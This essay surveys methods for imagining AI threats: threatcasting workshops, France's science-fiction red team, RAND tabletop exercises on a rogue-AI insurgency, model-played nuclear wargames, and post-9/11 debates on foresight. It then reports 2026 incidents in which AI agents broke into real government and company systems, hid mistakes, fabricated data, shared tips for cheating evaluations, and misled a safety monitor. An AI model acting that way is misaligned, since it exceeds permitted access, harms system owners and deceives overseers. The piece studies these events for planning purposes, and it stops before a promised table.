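Researchers at Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point use a method called threatcasting, in which small groups imagine a future threat and then work back to the steps that could prevent it. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) describes a one- or two-day workshop that looks ten years ahead. Participants have less reason to defend their current bosses and projects, which will probably be gone by then, but ten years is close enough to keep the stories near known technology.

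At a 2017 threatcasting workshop in Tempe, Arizona, for example, 47 participants from government, the military, companies, charities and universities heard talks by six experts. The talks covered subjects such as how to build AI without losing control of it, and the participants drew 90 points from them. Each group of three or four then rolled a 20-sided die to choose the points its story had to include, which stopped people from picking only those that suited the future they already expected. With one point from each expert, there were about 9.4 million possible combinations. Moderators in threatcasting go from group to group and question whether the stories are plausible, in place of the pairwise check that removes contradictions in morphological analysis.

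Each story needs a person in a place with a problem. One group invented Gill, a billionaire whose team is developing AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend persuades him to move the team to a university in a small, rich Middle Eastern country. In 2027 the team discovers that the country's government is using the AI to direct a robot army, which is attacking a neighbour's power grid. The group then considered what the government, as the adversary, would need to carry out the plot. It lacked AI experts, which is why it wanted Gill, and it needed a manufacturer willing to build the robots without raising suspicion.

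The group next worked backwards from 2027, marking "gates", which are actions that defenders control, and "flags", which are developments outside their control that suggest the threat is getting closer. Gill's group proposed three gates: working out which AI research could be turned into weapons and warning the researchers, getting countries to secure their infrastructure and add backups, and making AI research an open, collective effort. The third fits the story badly, because the adversary's main obstacle was its lack of expertise, and open research would have made that expertise easier to gain.

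The flags have a different weakness, which is that they can appear even in futures with no robot army. One flag was that market forces would drive AI development. That has clearly happened, but it would have happened in almost any future, so a defence ministry learns very little from it. A more useful flag was a government with plenty of money but little technology or regional influence, because it at least narrows down where to look.

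After the workshop, four researchers analysed the stories separately for 30 days so that no strong personality could sway the others, then met for a day to agree on the main threats. Participants had written more than ten stories about AI used for surveillance and coercion, but Vanatta and Johnson judged that these would not hold senior officers' attention. They instead wrote a new one, a four-page graphic novella about an army captain whom an AI radicalises without his noticing.

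*What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2019), from Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab, presents threatcasting as a way to imagine a broader range of threats than the two-axis method allows. The stories are varied, but that doesn't necessarily make them better guides. Vanatta and Johnson suggest that the method, using only the data of 1935, could have come closer than most to foreseeing Hiroshima, but they don't test this. They do propose checking later whether the flags appeared on time, which will soon be possible for Gill's story, set in 2027.

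### Science-fiction writers at the French defence ministry

In 2019 the Defence Innovation Agency of France's armed forces ministry launched the Red Team Défense, a group of science-fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators who imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), two of the organisers, explain that the ministry has to look far ahead because weapons take a long time to develop, even though it knows such projections are often wrong.

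*Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), an assessment for the French think tank Ifri, describes how the programme works. The writers form a red team and ministry staff form a blue team. Academics in a purple team supply expertise, a white team gives scientific advice, and a black team coordinates. The budget was more than €2 million. Over three seasons the writers produced eight public scenarios, on subjects including piracy, neural implants, a private rush into space and a bacterium that destroys plastic. Other scenarios remain classified.

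Some evidence suggests that people in the ministry used the work. The Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024* reports that the people responsible for defence foresight used the scenarios as a basis for discussion. Members of RADAR, the programme's successor, have started from the plastic-eating bacterium to study the resilience of French industry. According to the Agence de l'innovation de défense, planners of ORION 2026, a large military exercise, also drew on the Red Team's methods.

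Fayet and Férey found a more limited effect. Foresight staff credited the writers with drawing attention to neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare, but the scenarios had not spread through the whole ministry. Some officials found 2030–2060 too distant because the stories did not explain how the world would get from the present to that period. The published versions also left out the names of real adversaries, which made them harder to apply. Fayet and Férey call the programme partly a marketing tool. None of these accounts includes an example of a weapon, budget or doctrine that changed because of a scenario, though the classified work may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

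An older American exercise, Eligible Receiver, had a much clearer result. In 1997, hackers from the National Security Agency attacked the Pentagon's networks and got through them in four days. Fayet and Férey report that this led to a presidential directive the following year that counted cyberattacks among the threats to the country. Officials could hardly dismiss the danger as fiction because the hackers had broken into real systems, but nobody can stage such a demonstration with an adversary that does not exist yet.

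Success is also hard to recognise. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the aim as imagining threats so that they do not come true. If a threat never appears, the ministry cannot easily tell whether its precautions worked or the danger was never real.

### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND's exercises put less effort into the story and more into the people who respond to it. Its "Day After" format began with studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise, which RAND ran six times, about attacks on information systems during a conflict with Iran. Thirty years later, RAND adapted the format to AGI. According to Rich Girven, a member of the team, it had held 52 exercises using nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

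One of the nine is about an uncontrolled AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Participants represented their departments' interests but did not have to imitate real office-holders.

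In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants discuss how to respond and what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They have not communicated, and their motives are unknown. Participants decide what to do next and look back at their earlier advice.

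Smith and colleagues list these participants:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

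Two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts. Of the 17 with government experience, 11 were in the fourth run and only one was in the third. The results therefore reflect how policy researchers think a government should respond as much as how officials would respond.

Most importantly, the best response depended on the culprit, and the responses ruled one another out. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If it wrongly blames China for a rogue AI's attack, it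 will turn against a country whose help it urgently needs.

Analysts who watched the runs and reviewed the notes identified seven issues on which the participants' decisions turned:

| Issue | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who did this, and was China involved? |
| Further attacks | What similar attacks could come in the next few days? |
| Selective shutdown | Which vehicles, robots and control systems could the government switch off without switching off all of them? |
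| Vulnerable infrastructure | Which essential systems were most at risk, and how could operators disconnect them in time? |
| Social and economic measures | Which emergency measures would reduce the threat, and what else would they do to society? |
| Public reaction | Would people panic, or take matters into their own hands? |
| The AI's intentions | What did the agents want, and how could anyone communicate with them? |

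The first three came up in every run, and public reaction in two. Participants favoured more aggressive and disruptive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They knew so little about which infrastructure was vulnerable that they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

Participants also looked for measures they could take regardless of who was responsible. They settled on strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. They called these no-regret responses, but such measures can still be mistakes. A data centre may hold the records of dozens of hospitals, for example, and isolating it would do needless harm if it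 turned out not to be compromised. Strengthening cyberdefences is the safest of the three measures because it causes the least disruption.

In every run, participants wanted targeted shutdowns, ways to counterattack a rogue agent, backups for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to China set up before any crisis. They also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and find out who owned it. Some doubted that shutdown switches would work on compromised machines unless they were physically built in. In two runs, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

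### Other crises, other priorities

Cyber Surprise is another of RAND's nine scenarios. In Two Moonshots, the challenge comes from rival states and companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which participants learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Participants wanted to know whether either technical claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

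The participants' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The exercise showed that people with the same intelligence reports could recommend nearly opposite policies, but it could not establish who was right.

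*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with a total of 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them altogether, and about whether to restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

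*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how RAND also ran the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer would have meant opposing a company the state had funded and admitting that the government had supervised it badly. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring one company no longer helped. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, and asked for thresholds to be agreed in advance.

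Participants ask for what would help in the crisis they are given, such as biological surveillance during a virus outbreak or a way to identify the attacker after an anonymous cyberattack. A need that comes up in very different crises is more informative. In Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions, participants wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems without relying on the developers' word. The three are still not fully independent evidence, because RAND was involved in all of them.

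The US Army used a looser format in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary's AI launches repeated attacks and adapts to the Army's defences faster than people can respond. The executives took turns suggesting what to do, and officers questioned them.

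This exercise has the clearest link to decisions. The Army planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyberdefence units, using money set aside beforehand. It also began working on a "risk continuum", a policy on when agents may act with less human supervision. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 lessons, none of which was a product. But technology executives have an interest in recommending technology, and the scenario was written so that human defenders were too slow. In Robot Insurgency, where the agents had escaped control, participants wanted better ways to switch machines off. An army that ran only one of these exercises could easily miss much of what it needed to learn.

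### How much weight an exercise can bear

Smith and colleagues argue that exercises help when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem or how they are connected. Robot Insurgency was good at revealing both. Before the first run, a planner might have listed attribution as one technical task among many, but afterwards it was clear that the whole diplomatic response depended on it. Participants also found that they lacked information, legal and practical powers, and plans they would have needed within hours. A government can check whether each of these gaps exists in reality, for instance by asking whether anyone has a list of the robots in use and the authority to stop them.

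An exercise cannot show how likely the crisis is. After a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in the spring of 2025, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to act immediately, partly because the most challenging scenarios were becoming more plausible. They may be, but the evidence for that has to come from the development of AI itself. Discussing a scenario for a day adds no such evidence, and it may make the scenario seem more probable to the participants, as detailed stories tend to do.

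The findings also depend on the script. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a game that China always wins because it begins with China fully mobilised and American forces in the wrong place. Robot Insurgency has a similar problem. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, and many participants concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but the organisers had decided how far they would spread. Participants also get a confirmed culprit after one week, so they never spend months with only a probable one or find out that they have retaliated against the wrong country.

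Who attends also matters. RAND mostly invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or whose agencies AGI might affect, along with people who had shown an interest in the subject, so people who find the idea far-fetched were less likely to attend. RAND partly funded the work with philanthropic gifts, including some from donors known for their concern about AI risk, and states that donors have no influence over its findings.

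The last step, turning conversation into findings, relies on judgement. Notetakers recorded the capabilities that participants asked for and those that their discussion implied. Analysts then decided which issues had been decisive. Smith and colleagues report how many runs some topics came up in, but not how many of the 50 people held each view. They also made small changes to the script between runs, so a difference between two groups could come from either the people or the script. Their plan for later runs is more promising. They would give some groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, and the results would show whether these help participants.

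### AI models as players

Four runs are too few for a proper comparison, and senior officials have little time for more. A language model could play the same crisis hundreds of times. Models are already taking part in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where players' decisions affect what happens next. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russian side. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) examines whether the AI could credibly behave like a state. Army Times reported that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University planned to use agents as staff advisers and enemy leaders. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper on language models in open-ended wargames, where players can propose their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

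The relevance of the results to human conflict is disputed. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a wargame and found that their general behaviour overlapped considerably. But changing the descriptions of the simulated players' backgrounds had no effect on the models, and the discussions the models invented between players were farcical. The paper advises against using models as direct substitutes for human judgement.

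Kenneth Payne ran a series of simulated nuclear crises and found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie responded in War on the Rocks (2026) that games played only by models rest on a category error, because wargames are a way of studying how people think in a conflict. They argued that a game without people can show how models behave but reveals very little about a nuclear crisis run by humans. They attributed the models' aggression to training texts that contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

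In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) then ran their own game, with models playing two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, that had a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the aggression comes from the goals game designers set, not from the models' training.

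League and Dawson caution that their evidence is limited. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players began without assigned goals and could make any move they liked, and League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. Training might also explain why a model pursues an assigned goal so ruthlessly, in which case both sides are partly right.

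Settling this requires games that change one thing at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does so with nine models and a fictional struggle between Alpha and Beta over a resource called oranium. Every model receives the same history of nine rounds and then chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only the language of the prompt varies. While preparing the experiment, the researchers found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A planner's impression of how cautious the models are would therefore depend heavily on which version the planner relied on.

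Panda and Reddie's objection is weaker for a scenario about a rogue AI, because the adversary is not human. Nobody plays the agents in Robot Insurgency. The organisers decided before each run what the agents would do in the second week. A language model could take that role and react to the officials, which would at least make the opponent less predictable. But if League and Dawson are right, the model's behaviour would depend heavily on the goal it was given, and the officials in Robot Insurgency do not know the agents' goals. Whoever wrote the model's instructions would still be inventing the adversary.

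## Should planners prepare for adversaries no one has yet seen?

Preparing for an invented adversary takes money and attention that a government could spend on threats it has already met. People argued about whether this was worthwhile long before AI agents existed. Much of the argument dates from the years after 11 September 2001, when American officials asked why they had not foreseen hijackers flying airliners into buildings. Critics soon asked whether the same officials were now imagining too many threats.

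### A failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, finds failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The report's executive summary, which OnTheIssues excerpts, calls the failure of imagination the most important. Yet several people had thought of such an attack. In August 1998, intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report of a plot by some Libyans to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. A year later, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among al-Qaeda's options. They thought it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as too unrealistic.

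Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in 1998 in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to set the rules for using force, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without settling the problem. Three years later, officials were still improvising the authority to use force during the September 11 attacks.

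The commission thought the government lacked a routine for acting on such ideas. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed methods against surprise attack, nearly all with the same four steps: imagine how an attack might happen, identify signs that would give it away, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commission found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied these steps to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It argues that if analysts had looked at a suicide hijacking from the attackers' side, they would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda needed someone who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a warning sign. In August 2001, top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warnings.

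This looks easier in hindsight than it was. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands. The commission also concedes that it cannot know whether any particular step would have stopped the plot. It has better evidence for the narrower claim that officials who wait for a crisis have to invent their response during it. The commission observes that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor, and that it may be too late once everyone can see the danger.

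Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply the same argument to AI. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events, but mostly had not planned for the most challenging forms they might take. AI could be even more disruptive, so Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for difficult trade-offs now, whether or not those leaders expect much from the technology. This advice is milder than the title, since being ready to change a plan does not require assuming the worst. Their evidence is also one-sided, because all three examples are crises that happened. A fair count would include threats that looked just as serious but came to nothing.

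### Movie plots

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, has spent two decades arguing against this kind of planning. In *Movie-Plot Threats* (2005), he complained that officials were defending against specific film-like stories instead of the broad threat of terrorism. For example, after a man hid a bomb in his shoes, every passenger had to take theirs off. He adds in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* that such defences work only if officials guess the plot correctly. In New Internationalist, he explained that he prefers investigation, intelligence and emergency response because they help whatever the attackers do.

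He also rejects the commission's diagnosis. In a column that Boing Boing (2009) quotes, he blamed the attacks on failures of coordination and local control inside the FBI, and on the attackers' luck. The commission's own account gives him considerable support, because many people had imagined hijacked planes. Yet Clarke's exercise shows that a scenario can be useful even when its plot is wrong. The terrorists of 2001 used airliners full of passengers and no explosives, but the missing line of authority still mattered. Replying to a reader in 2005, Schneier said he wanted security that worked even if officials "didn't know" what was coming. A scenario can help with that if planners use it to find a general weakness and then set the plot aside.

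His later essay, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010), argues more broadly that worst-case thinking counts the possible harm from an action but leaves out the benefits, and that it can support any position or its opposite. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, for instance, fear of China and fear of AI itself led participants to nearly opposite policies. The best reply is to compare the worst cases of both policies, which at least stops either side from presenting its own fear as the only one.

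Schneier also accuses worst-case thinkers of demanding proof that the worst case is impossible. He would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to change the status quo. But with AI agents, the change is often the deployment itself. If a hospital wants an agent to run its purchasing, then by Schneier's rule the hospital should show that the benefits justify the risk, though it need not prove that nothing could go wrong.

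Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) argues that when the worst case is extremely unlikely, considering it causes needless fear that far outweighs the benefits. This is a good reason to be careful about publicising scenarios, but a weaker reason to avoid an exercise for a dozen officials who already know the scenario is invented.

### What a precaution would have to prevent

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States had spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after the September 11 attacks. They accused officials of fixating on worst cases and exaggerating what terrorists could do. They calculated that the extra spending would be worth the money only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like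 the one that failed in Times Square in 2010.

The calculation behind such a test is simple. If a measure costs C a year and would prevent a share r of a loss L, it breaks even when the yearly probability of the loss is

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a health ministry could pay £20 million a year for backup systems that would prevent a tenth of the damage from a £50 billion collapse of hospital computing. The backups would break even if the collapse had a 0.4% chance of happening each year, or one in 250. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than that should favour the backups, at least on financial grounds.

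Mueller and Stewart's approach allows some responses to an unusual threat. In 2008 they estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, and air marshals about $180 million. Both measures guard against hijackers reaching the controls, but the doors are more than 200 times as cost-effective.

Applying the test to AI is harder because nobody has decades of records on uncontrolled agents. The probability is unknown, and the loss could be far larger than anything terrorists have caused. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that governments also have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Decision rules that don't need probabilities exist for such cases, but the break-even figure is still worth calculating because it shows how likely supporters of a measure must think the danger is, and others can then challenge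 them.

The "one percent doctrine" shows what can happen when officials skip that step. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was considering reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Suskind argues that the same thinking led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the government had feared.

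Treating a 1% chance as a certainty gives the danger a hundred times the weight it deserves. It also biases the comparison, because nobody inflated the dangers of the invasion of Iraq in the same way. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city is still intolerable, as a defender of Cheney could fairly say, and it justifies a great deal of investigation and protection, but not an action that would be right only if the threat were certain, such as starting a war or, in the case of AI, permanently banning agents from every hospital.

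### What the agents of 2026 did

Until recently, both sides had to argue about AI from analogies, but the incidents of 2026 offer some direct evidence. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

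OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about its Medicare breach for 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

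OpenAI apologised for the incidents and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its handling of the incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

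OpenAI published six other cases on 16 September, including attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of the four as "critical", yet it took months to discover and disclose them.

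Some of the agents worked together. They used the German wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations (Fortune, 2026). Agents had used an OpenAI file-sharing service similarly in an incident that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 agents were involved, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits.

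The four incidents at Anthropic happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

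Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make the real setting plainer, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and METR has begun an independent investigation.

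### How the incidents compare with the stories

| Feature | Usual imagined adversary | Incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Pursues hostile aims of its own | Pursued an assigned task by unauthorised means |
| Concealment | Hides from its owners | Anthropic found no attempt in its four incidents; some OpenAI cases involved hiding mistakes |
| Spread | Copies itself across the world's networks | Anthropic's models acted alone; some of OpenAI's agents shared methods on message boards |
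| Scale of harm | Many deaths, or the loss of essential services | Break-ins, copied data and some deleted records |
| Attribution | Nobody knows who is responsible | The developers' own records identified the agent, once somebody searched them |

The scenarios were right about several things. *AI 2027* raised the concern that an agent could break into other computers. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, operators occasionally lose control of agents, which then gather resources. Mythos 5 did a little of this when it looked online for money to pay for something it needed.

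The stories were less accurate about motive and setting. None of the four Anthropic models had a goal beyond its exercise, as far as the company could tell, and the trouble began in a badly configured test rather than with a cunning escape. The stories also tend to assume that an agent that is hard to detect must be hiding. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An agent can therefore go undetected because it is wrong about where it is, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

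These details seem to support the view, held by many who regard AI as a normal technology, that speculation distracts from ordinary failures. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face break-in more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions, so fixing the configuration would not have helped. Planners need the basics, but they also need to consider what an agent might do with legitimate access, and doing so will often lead them to recommend those same basics.

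The Medicare breach also shows how an accident could lead to escalation. If Australian analysts had noticed the intrusion in June, they would have seen an unknown party try one health agency and then break into another. The obvious suspect would have been a criminal gang or a foreign state. Schneier warns that worst-case thinking leads people to act as if a threat were imminent. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a wrong guess about the culprit would have turned a government against a country whose help it needed.

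Officials are most likely to mistake an error for an attack if they have imagined only enemies. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. A security team that has rehearsed an intrusion caused by an AI agent's mistake will know to check for that explanation, and which developers to call, before it accuses a government.

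### Why the cases do not settle the odds

The disclosed incidents don't give planners the rate they need, which is the rate among agents that have real access, face a task they cannot complete honestly, and run under the safeguards of ordinary use. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, which the company found among roughly 141,000 in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found only those three incidents and a fourth, involving seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

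The absence of a catastrophe is not very reassuring either. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. For 481 million transcripts, that limit is about one in 160 million. At exactly that rate, 2 billion runs would produce about 12 catastrophes, and OpenAI's review alone covered billions. The true number could be zero, since the rule gives only an upper bound. The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the models, their tasks and their permissions keep changing.

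Because of how they came to light, the known cases understate the danger from AI agents in some ways and overstate it in others. Companies chose what to search for and what to publish, and OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks a standard for such disclosures. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Searches are also least likely to find agents that hide well, the kind that worries people most. But the models at Anthropic had been told to attack something and were running without their normal safeguards, so they were probably more dangerous than an AI agent that handles a hospital's purchasing.

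The trend is also unclear. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The incidents do show that agents sometimes break into real systems without being asked to, and that their developers may not notice for months. Anyone who doubted either point in 2025 should have changed their mind, but it is still reasonable to think a catastrophe very unlikely or quite likely.

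### Four tests for a scenario

Planners therefore need a way to decide which invented adversaries to spend time on. A scenario should include each causal step from present conditions to the harm, and what the adversary would need at each one. Listing these for the suicide hijacking would have revealed the need for a trained pilot. A health ministry might write that a hospital's agent has internet access, receives a task it cannot complete properly, looks for a way round, and finds a poorly protected system at another hospital. Specialists can challenge any of those steps, which they could not do if the scenario were only "the AI takes over the hospitals". The incidents of 2026 also provide some evidence for each step.

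The scenario should also be relevant to a decision that someone could make. Clarke's exercise was, since officials could have set up a quick way to get orders from the president. But nobody solved the problem the exercise revealed, which shows that someone must be responsible for the decision. The ministry in the example could name an official to decide by a set date whether software suppliers must report an agent's break-in within 24 hours.

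Planners also need early signs they can observe. Hospitals could count how often their agents try to reach off-limits systems, and look closer if the count rises. Such signs may still go unused. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Applied strictly, this test would exclude the adversary that many researchers fear most, an agent that gives no warning because it conceals its aims until it acts. Planners could sensibly compromise by using this scenario only to justify measures that work without warning, such as limiting how many systems any one agent can reach.

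Finally, the response should be useful against other threats. A security inbox that someone reads day and night would have saved most of the 36 hours that Services Australia lost, and would work just as well for warnings about criminals. But some worthwhile measures address only one threat. If the ministry wants a laboratory solely for examining escaped AI models, it should calculate and publish the break-even probability, so that people who find it implausible can dispute it.

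The 1998 hijacking scenario would have passed all four tests. Some of the other theories competing for Clarke's attention, most of which came to nothing, would very likely have passed too. If more scenarios pass than a ministry can prepare for, it can start with the responses that several of them have in common.

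## Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

Planners who have decided which futures to take seriously must still choose a policy, and a policy that does very well in one future may be a disaster in another. If everyone agreed how likely each future was, analysts could work out which policy would do best on average. When people disagree, analysts can compare policies in other ways, but these methods can lead to different choices even when applied to the same figures.

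### Three policies for an electricity company

In an invented example, an electricity company must decide how much freedom to give AI agents that would match supply to demand, plan repairs and switch equipment on and off across its network. Under free use, the agents act without asking anyone. Under human approval, a member of staff approves every action first. Under staged use, the agents gain freedom step by step, the company isolates the systems they work on from one another, and trained crews can run the network by hand if necessary.

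The company considers three futures. The agents may prove reliable, they may err together (perhaps because they all run on one model and misread the same weather data), or they may escape the company's control. These are the net benefits in millions of pounds a year:

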